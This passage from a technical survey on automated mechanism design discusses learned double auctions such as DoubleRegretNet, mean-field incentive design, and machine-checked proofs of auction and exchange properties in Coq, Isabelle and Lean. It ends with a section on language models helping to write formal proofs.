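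$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\sum_i \pi_i(\theta)\Bigr] + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{rgt}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \mathrm{rgt}_i^2.$$

Like the multipliers in a linear program, the numbers $\lambda_i$ set a penalty on each bidder's regret. At regular intervals, the training program adds $\rho\,\mathrm{rgt}_i$ to $\lambda_i$, so the penalty keeps rising as long as the bidder can gain by lying.

To estimate regret, the program draws random type profiles and looks for the most profitable lie in each. It starts with a false report and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction increases the liar's payoff. It then changes the network to make the lies it found less profitable.

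Low measured regret doesn't prove that a mechanism is nearly truthful. The search for lies may stop at one that is better than any similar lie but worse than a very different one, so the true regret may be higher than the estimate. The program also tests only a sample of profiles. Even when the average is accurate, some participants may gain much more from lying than others, and an average of 0.005 could mean that one participant in a hundred can gain 0.5. The linear program checks every lie on a finite list, and GemNet's learned menus are truthful by construction, but RegretNet has neither guarantee.

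### A learned double auction

Suehara and colleagues adapted RegretNet to double auctions in 2024. They write that nobody had designed a double auction automatically before, which overlooks the evolutionary work. Their approach does appear to differ from that work, because it aims for a truthful one-shot mechanism instead of rules for strategic traders.

Their system, DoubleRegretNet, contains three networks. One gives the probability that each buyer trades with each seller, another sets what buyers pay, and the third sets what sellers receive. The design treats the four standard goals differently:

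- **Individual rationality** holds by construction. The payment network can only choose a fraction of the buyer's bid, and the revenue network can only choose an amount at or above the seller's ask.
- **Efficiency** is the objective, since training maximizes the total gain from trade.
- **Truthfulness** depends on a penalty for regret, as in RegretNet.
- **Budget balance** depends on a similar penalty for the average deficit.

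The researchers trained the system on 640,000 random profiles, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For one buyer and one seller, it learned to set a price of about 0.5. This fits Hagerty and Rogerson's result that fixed prices are essentially the only exactly truthful option in that case.

The next table adds DoubleRegretNet's results in larger markets to the earlier figures for McAfee's rule and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

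| | 2 buyers, 2 sellers | 3 buyers, 3 sellers | 5 buyers, 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, McAfee | 0.376 | 0.640 | 1.074 |
| Gain, DoubleRegretNet | 0.413 | 0.683 | 1.123 |
| Gain, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.437 | 0.703 | 1.135 |
| Deficit, DoubleRegretNet | 0.00002 | 0.00007 | 0.00015 |
| Deficit, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.220 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Regret per trader, DoubleRegretNet | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

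DoubleRegretNet's gain is 10% higher than McAfee's in the smallest market and 5% higher in the largest. It almost eliminates the deficit, and its matches are nearly deterministic even though it can use lotteries.

The regret, which Suehara and colleagues call very small, looks larger when compared with what traders earn. With five buyers and five sellers, the average gain per trader is at most 0.112, so a regret of 0.010 means lying could raise a typical trader's profit by about 9%. In the smallest market the figure is about 5%. But regret measures what a trader could gain by lying if they knew everyone else's offers, and a trader who had to guess them would gain less.

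Some of DoubleRegretNet's advantage may also depend on traders telling the truth when lying would be more profitable. If traders' values are uniform and there are five on each side, the best Bayes-Nash mechanism that needs no subsidy on average captures 99.0% of the ideal gain. DoubleRegretNet captures 98.9%, even though it aims for dominant strategies and no deficit in any individual case. For one buyer and one seller, these stricter requirements reduce the best possible share from 84% to 75%. The reduction may be much smaller in a larger market, but measuring the gain again after letting the traders lie would help to show whether that explains the result.

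### Training through computed equilibria

Training for low regret makes sense only if the market can ask for everyone's values at once. For other markets, a designer can train the rules on the behaviour they are expected to produce. Let $w$ be the adjustable numbers in the rules, $\sigma$ the equilibrium behaviour under those rules, and $G$ the designer's objective. A small change in the rules affects the objective at the rate

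$$\frac{dG}{dw} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dw}.$$

For example, an exchange that raises its fee earns more from each trade, which is the direct effect $\partial G/\partial w$. The remaining term covers the trades it loses because traders change their behaviour. An evolutionary search has to try different fees to find both effects, whereas this formula gives the direction to move the fee and the approximate effect of a small change.

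The derivative $d\sigma/dw$ may not exist, because a game can have several separate Nash equilibria and a slight change in the rules can make one of them disappear, causing behaviour to change abruptly. Thoma and colleagues avoid this by using *correlated equilibria*, in which a coordinator advises the players and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so there are no gaps between them. If the definition also allows very small gains from disobeying, the most random equilibrium is unique and almost always changes smoothly with the rules. Besides scheduling, they tested the method on contracts and on adjusting a game's payoffs to produce a desired equilibrium.

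In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) consider games with very many similar participants. They replace the participants with an infinite crowd in which no individual affects the whole, so the program only has to track how many people are in each situation and what they do. To find an equilibrium, the program repeatedly shifts behaviour towards actions with higher expected payoffs. It then works backwards through these steps to calculate how a change in the rules would change the final behaviour. Storing every step would take too much memory, so the program stores only some and recomputes the rest, which reduces memory use by up to 80%.

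The researchers prove that the approximation improves as the number of participants $N$ grows. If real participants follow the strategy computed for the infinite crowd, the most any of them could gain by deviating shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, and so does the designer's loss from using the approximation. With a hundred times as many participants, the bounds on both errors fall to a tenth. The proof also covers auctions held in sequence, which are harder to analyse because a tiny change in a bid can turn a loser into a winner. In the experiments, the learned auctions earned substantially more than auctions in which winners pay their own bids.

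Neither paper's experiments include double auctions, but a designer could apply the same idea to one with adjustable rules. Treating traders as an infinite crowd would be most accurate in large markets, where simple rules such as McAfee's already capture almost all the gains from trade. The method would therefore be more useful there for other goals, such as raising fee income or stabilizing prices. Better rules could increase the gains from trade by more in a market with only a few traders, but the approximation is least reliable there because one trader can move the price.

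## Specifications in logic and machine-checked proofs

A simulated market or a trained network can do well in every test and still fail for traders or reports that nobody tried. A proof can rule these failures out. The linear program comes with a proof, but that proof covers only one setting and the types listed in the program. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding covers any number of bidders with any values, and computers can now check arguments of that kind.

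Conitzer and Sandholm's method computes the best rules for one given setting. *Verification* instead starts with an existing mechanism and is used to prove that it has a certain property in every setting of a class. It doesn't optimize anything, so an auction verified to be truthful may still earn very little. In *synthesis*, the designer writes a logical formula that describes the rules and goals, and an algorithm looks for a mechanism that satisfies it. The formula can leave gaps for the algorithm to fill, and the mechanism can have several rounds.

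### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Coq, Lean and Isabelle are the best known. Proof assistants include tools that search for proofs. In Coq and Lean, bugs in these tools can't cause a wrong proof to be accepted, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every proof they find. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022), in *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, put the size of Coq's kernel at about 10,000 lines of code. Similarly, an optimality certificate for a linear program can be checked without trusting the solver that found it, and checking it is much easier than finding it.

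As with those certificates, a valid proof can still be about the wrong problem, so readers have to read the definitions and the statement, even though they can skip the proof.

Jouvelot and Gallego Arias built a Coq library of mechanism design called mech.v. In it, a mechanism is a function $m$ from everyone's actions to an outcome, and a strategy $s$ gives each participant $i$ an action $s_i$. The strategy is dominant if, for every participant $i$ and every combination of actions $s'$,

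$$U_i\bigl(m(s_i, s'_{-i})\bigr) \;\ge\; U_i\bigl(m(s')\bigr).$$

In Coq, this is written `forall i s', dominates geq s s' i`, where `geq` means "greater than or equal" and `dominates` is defined earlier. The researchers prove that in every truthful mechanism, honest reporting is dominant in this sense.

The proof that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is truthful follows the usual argument that one part of a participant's payment doesn't depend on their report, and that reporting honestly makes the mechanism maximize the rest of their utility. In Coq, the user also has to prove details that a human reader takes for granted, such as that changing one entry in the list of reports leaves the others unchanged.

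This proof can also be used to show that other mechanisms are truthful. Suppose a search page has two advertising slots. Users click on the top one with probability 0.5 and on the other with probability 0.3, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5. In the search advertising version of the mechanism, the top advertiser pays 8 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 5 × 0.3 = 3.1 each time the page appears. The general mechanism charges the top advertiser the value that the other two lose because it takes part. Together they would get 8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.5 without it and get 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 with it, so the charge is again 3.1. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias proved that the two versions always agree, so the proof that the general mechanism is truthful also covers the advertising auction. Proving the auction truthful directly turned out to be much more cumbersome.

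The library also contains counterexamples for auctions that aren't truthful. One is for the generalized second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. In the example, the top advertiser would pay 8 per click and gain 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. If she bid 7 instead, she would drop to the lower slot, pay 5 per click and gain 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

So far, mech.v covers only deterministic mechanisms, and its general Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism assumes that two outcomes never tie for the best.

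### Verifying truthfulness on average

Bayes-Nash truthfulness is harder to verify because the proof involves probabilities. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, verified it for a procedure that can turn any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a truthful mechanism. Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian had published the procedure in 2011 with a pen-and-paper proof.

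Suppose the painting is worth either 20 or 80 to Ana, with equal probability. A badly designed algorithm gives it to her with probability 0.7 if she reports 20 and 0.3 if she reports 80, so she should always report 20. The procedure repairs this in four steps:

1. Draw another value from the prior and place it and Ana's report in random order. These are the *replicas*.
2. Draw two more values from the prior, the *surrogates*.
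3. Use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to match replicas with surrogates, as if the replicas were bidders and the surrogates were goods. A surrogate is worth whatever someone of the replica's type could expect if the algorithm received that surrogate as their report.
4. Give the algorithm the surrogate matched with Ana's report, and charge her the price from step 3.

Suppose Ana reports 80, the other replica is 20, and the surrogates are 20 and 80. The surrogate 20 is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to Ana and 14 to the other replica, while the surrogate 80 is worth 24 to Ana and 6 to the other replica. Giving Ana the surrogate 20 produces the higher total, 62 instead of 38. She pays the 8 that the other replica loses, which leaves her 48. The procedure has already replaced her report with the profitable false one and charged her for it, so she has no reason to lie herself.

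The proof relies on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism being truthful and on Ana's surrogate having the same distribution as her true value if she reports honestly. The distribution matters because the algorithm receives everyone else's surrogates instead of their reports. If the surrogates had a different distribution, the expected values in step 3 would be wrong.

Barthe and colleagues express truthfulness as a relation between two runs of a program that calculates one participant's utility. The true type is the same in both runs. The participant reports it in the first run and may report anything in the second:

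$$\text{type}_1=\text{type}_2 \ \text{ and }\ \text{report}_1=\text{type}_1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{utility}_1\ge\text{utility}_2.$$

They wrote the procedure as a program and annotated it with this condition and some intermediate facts. Automatic solvers proved all but three of the resulting claims, and the researchers proved two routine ones by hand in Coq. To prove the last, the fact about the surrogates' distribution, they used a tool designed for cryptography and rewrote the program in small steps, each version equivalent to the one before, until only a single draw from the prior remained. The main step was to show that it makes no difference whether the program picks Ana's position before or after the matching.

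The result holds for any number of participants, any set of types and any algorithm, whereas the linear program needs a finite list of types and a table that grows exponentially with the number of participants. But the procedure doesn't find the best mechanism for a given objective. The verified version is also idealized, because it uses exact averages over the other participants' types.

Emilio Gallego Arias worked on this project before mech.v, and he and Jouvelot later criticized the project's tools. The automatic solvers don't produce proofs that a small kernel can check. The researchers also had to assume parts of probability theory as axioms, and if any of these contradicted each other, anything would be provable.

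In *Sound Auction Specification and Implementation* (2015), Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat used Isabelle to verify a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction for bundles of goods. They proved that prices are never negative and that the auction never sells the same item twice, and they generated a working program from the verified definitions. They didn't prove truthfulness, but an auction house may care more about the properties they proved, because selling the same licence to two bidders would do more harm than letting a bidder gain slightly by lying.

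### Proof as a substitute for simplicity

People who don't believe that honesty is in their interest may try to manipulate even a truthful mechanism, which is a reason to use only simple ones. One response is to use obviously strategy-proof rules, but they exclude many good mechanisms. Barthe and colleagues instead propose giving participants a formal proof that the mechanism is truthful. Writing the proof is hard, but the designer does it only once. Each participant can then run a checker without understanding the proof, so complex mechanisms would be as usable as simple ones.

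They cite evidence of this problem. Officials in Denver and New Orleans told parents to list schools in their true order of preference, which was the best strategy, but few of the parents researchers interviewed trusted this advice. In an Israeli system that assigns psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, although honesty was a dominant strategy.

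This evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy, because the parents had already heard the truth from people who knew it. To benefit from a formal proof, they would have to trust the checker, understand the formal statement well enough to see that it applies to them, and believe that the school district runs the verified program. The proposal is more convincing for software agents, regulators and companies with expert advisers.

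It is also more convincing for dominant strategies than for Bayes-Nash truthfulness. Someone who completely accepts a proof of the weaker property may still have a reason to lie if they think the other participants don't accept it.

### Synthesis from a logical formula

Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, write their specifications in *Strategy Logic*, a language for statements about what players in a game can achieve, such as that Ana has a strategy that eventually wins her the painting, whatever Ben does. In the quantitative version they use, a formula has a value between −1 and 1 instead of being true or false. When "and" joins two conditions, the result takes the lower of their values. A formula can also represent a quantity such as total welfare, so that better mechanisms give it higher values.

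One of their examples is the Japanese auction, in which the price rises in steps until only one bidder remains. Eight rules describe the procedure. For instance, the price starts at 0, it rises by a fixed amount while the item is unsold, and the winner pays the final price. The rules don't specify how a bidder's decision to accept or decline a price affects whether they stay in, so the algorithm has to determine this. A ninth rule states the goal that, for every type profile, the game must have a Nash equilibrium in which the bidder who values the item most wins it and nobody ends up worse off.

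If the basic quantities, such as prices, can take only finitely many values, so can the whole formula, so the algorithm can list every value the formula might have. It checks each value, from the highest down, to see whether any game gives the formula at least that value, and it returns the first game it finds. That game is optimal because the algorithm has already ruled out every higher value.

With 10 basic values and a formula of length 20, the list could have up to $10^{20}$ entries. But a game that reaches one value also reaches every lower one, so an algorithm that repeatedly halved the list would need at most 67 checks. The length of the list is therefore a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of each check.

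No algorithm can perform this check for every formula. Mittelmann and colleagues show that one exists in two cases, provided that the basic quantities take finitely many values. In the first, the designer fixes the available actions in advance, as in the Japanese auction with its two actions. In the second, the participants take turns, as in their English auction with two bidders.

Even then, the bound on computing time for both examples is triply exponential in the length of the formula. It grows like $2^{2^{2^n}}$, which is 65,536 for $n = 2$ and about $10^{77}$ for $n = 3$. Without the requirement about equilibria, the bound would be doubly exponential. The researchers prove that suitable mechanisms exist for both auctions and that the algorithm would find them, but they report no running times.

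They argue that the cost depends only on the formula, which is usually short. The nine rules are short, but the ninth has to hold for every type profile, so the full formula contains one copy of it per profile. With three bidders and ten possible types each, there are 720 copies, even though the example assumes that no two bidders have the same type. The formula therefore grows with the number of participants much as Conitzer and Sandholm's table does.

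The goal in the ninth rule is also weaker than truthfulness. It applies to each type profile separately, as if the bidders knew each other's values, and it requires only that *some* equilibrium is good. Even selling the painting to the highest bidder for the amount they bid would meet it, because Ana would know how much to bid to beat Ben.

The advantage of Strategy Logic is that it can describe auctions with several rounds and combine rules, timing and equilibrium requirements in one specification. Because formulas have degrees of satisfaction, the algorithm can also look for the best compromise when an impossibility theorem rules out a perfect mechanism, as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does for trade. However, neither of the worked examples is a double auction.

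Checking an existing mechanism is much easier. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice*, prove that a computer can check a given finite mechanism against a formula in memory that grows only polynomially. This is *model checking*, which examines one finite model automatically. A proof in Coq can cover infinitely many settings but usually needs human help.

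Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel (2025), in *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, apply model checking to markets in which several sellers compete by paying buyers to invite their friends. In one example, a seller with a budget of 5 would end with 7 if she sold to her best current buyer, who would pay 2. If she instead spends the whole budget on an invitation, she reaches a buyer who pays 9. Their method can check whether the sellers' decisions form a Nash equilibrium. It takes the buyers' values as given, so it doesn't address whether buyers would report them honestly.

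### Verified matching for exchanges

Researchers have verified double auctions in Coq since 2020, when Sarswat and Singh, in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, treated clearing houses where each trader wants to buy or sell one unit. Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh (2021), in *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets*, extended this to orders for several units. The most complete version for clearing houses is by Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, who prove theorems about these properties:

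| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Individually rational | Each trade's price lies between the bid and the ask |
| Fair | No order trades unless every better order on the same side trades in full; earlier orders win ties |
| Uniform | All trades have the same price |
| Optimal-uniform | No other set of trades at a single price has a larger volume |
| Maximum | No other set of trades has a larger volume, even with different prices |

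They verified two algorithms. One always produces a fair, optimal-uniform set of trades, and the other always produces a fair, maximum set. In the earlier market with four buyers and four sellers, the uniform-price algorithm arranges three trades and the other arranges all four. "Maximum" refers to trading volume, and the traders' gains are smaller with four trades than with three.

None of the theorems concerns incentives, and the uniform-price algorithm isn't truthful. It sets the price at the ask of the last seller who trades, so that seller may gain by asking for more. Individual rationality is also defined only in terms of the offers, so it guarantees that a buyer never pays more than their bid, but not that the bid matches what the item is worth to them.

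A regulator can still use the theorems to check whether an exchange follows its own rules. Garg and colleagues proved that a given order trades the same total quantity in every fair, optimal-uniform set of trades. The regulator can therefore run the verified program on the exchange's orders and compare the resulting quantities with those the exchange recorded. Any difference means the exchange broke the rules or its records are wrong.

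The researchers tried this with one day's data for 100 stocks from a major exchange, and the program reported violations for three. In each case, the exchange had not matched a sell order that accepted any price. The records also contained updates with a limit price equal to the auction price and a timestamp that matched the auction to the microsecond. The researchers suspect that the exchange's own system generated these updates under some unusual rule, so the reported violations may not be real.

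For continuous trading, researchers first had to find a precise specification. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, identified three properties:

- **Positive spread:** after each order, the best remaining bid is below the best remaining ask, so the market has missed no possible trade.
- **Price-time priority:** an incoming order trades with the best-priced waiting orders first, and with the earliest of those at the same price.
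- **Conservation:** the market subtracts traded quantities correctly and changes nothing else.

They proved that any two programs with these properties arrange the same trades whenever they receive the same orders in the same sequence. The first verified program took a few days to process ten million orders. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024), Garg and Sarswat reduced this to less than two minutes by storing the waiting orders in search trees instead of lists, and they proved in Coq that the output stays the same.

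These theorems don't concern incentives either, and they don't imply efficiency. If traders arrive in an unlucky order, a verified program reproduces the resulting loss of efficiency exactly. Nobody knows the equilibria of such a market, so a proof assistant couldn't be used to prove a theorem about how people trade in it.

For one-shot markets, McAfee proved in 1992 that his rule is truthful. Nobody seems to have machine-checked his proof, although it is short and his rule fits the general definition of a mechanism in mech.v.

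### Formalization with AI

Translating a paper into a proof assistant's language used to require a specialist, but language models now do much of the translation. Nikhil Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library in which models write all the Lean code. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalized papers on economics and computation and 4 partly formalized ones, in almost a million lines. It includes definitions and results about truthfulness, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and several kinds of auction. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription.

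Lean checks the proofs, so the main risk is that a model translates a definition or theorem incorrectly. Garg's system collects each paper's definitions and theorem statements in a short file for people to check, and another model also reviews them. But nobody systematically checks the shared library, so a wrong definition of truthfulness there could affect every paper that uses it. In the slower approach of Bei and colleagues (2026), whose library is also called *EconCSLib*, human experts write the main definitions and statements, and models help with the proofs.

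Two of Garg's unfinished papers depend on results from computational complexity that aren't yet available in Lean. A formal version of Conitzer and Sandholm's NP-completeness proofs would need similar foundations.

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) is about the share of the best possible welfare that a fixed price can guarantee for one buyer and one seller. One of the researchers formalized the core results in Lean with the help of an AI agent. Other parts involve calculations too long to check by hand, including an example with 131 types, so the researchers published programs for these that anyone can rerun. Language models helped write some of the code, but the checks don't depend on them.

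A formalization can also omit the proof of an important theorem. For *Timing, Entry, and Revenue in Clock-Based Platform Markets* (2026), the researchers used AI tools to produce 57 theorems and lemmas in Lean, which cover the paper's algebra and inequalities. Lean lets users mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", and one such mark remains, on the theorem that an equilibrium exists when both sides of the market decide whether to enter. The paper proves this theorem outside Lean, using a standard fixed-point result.
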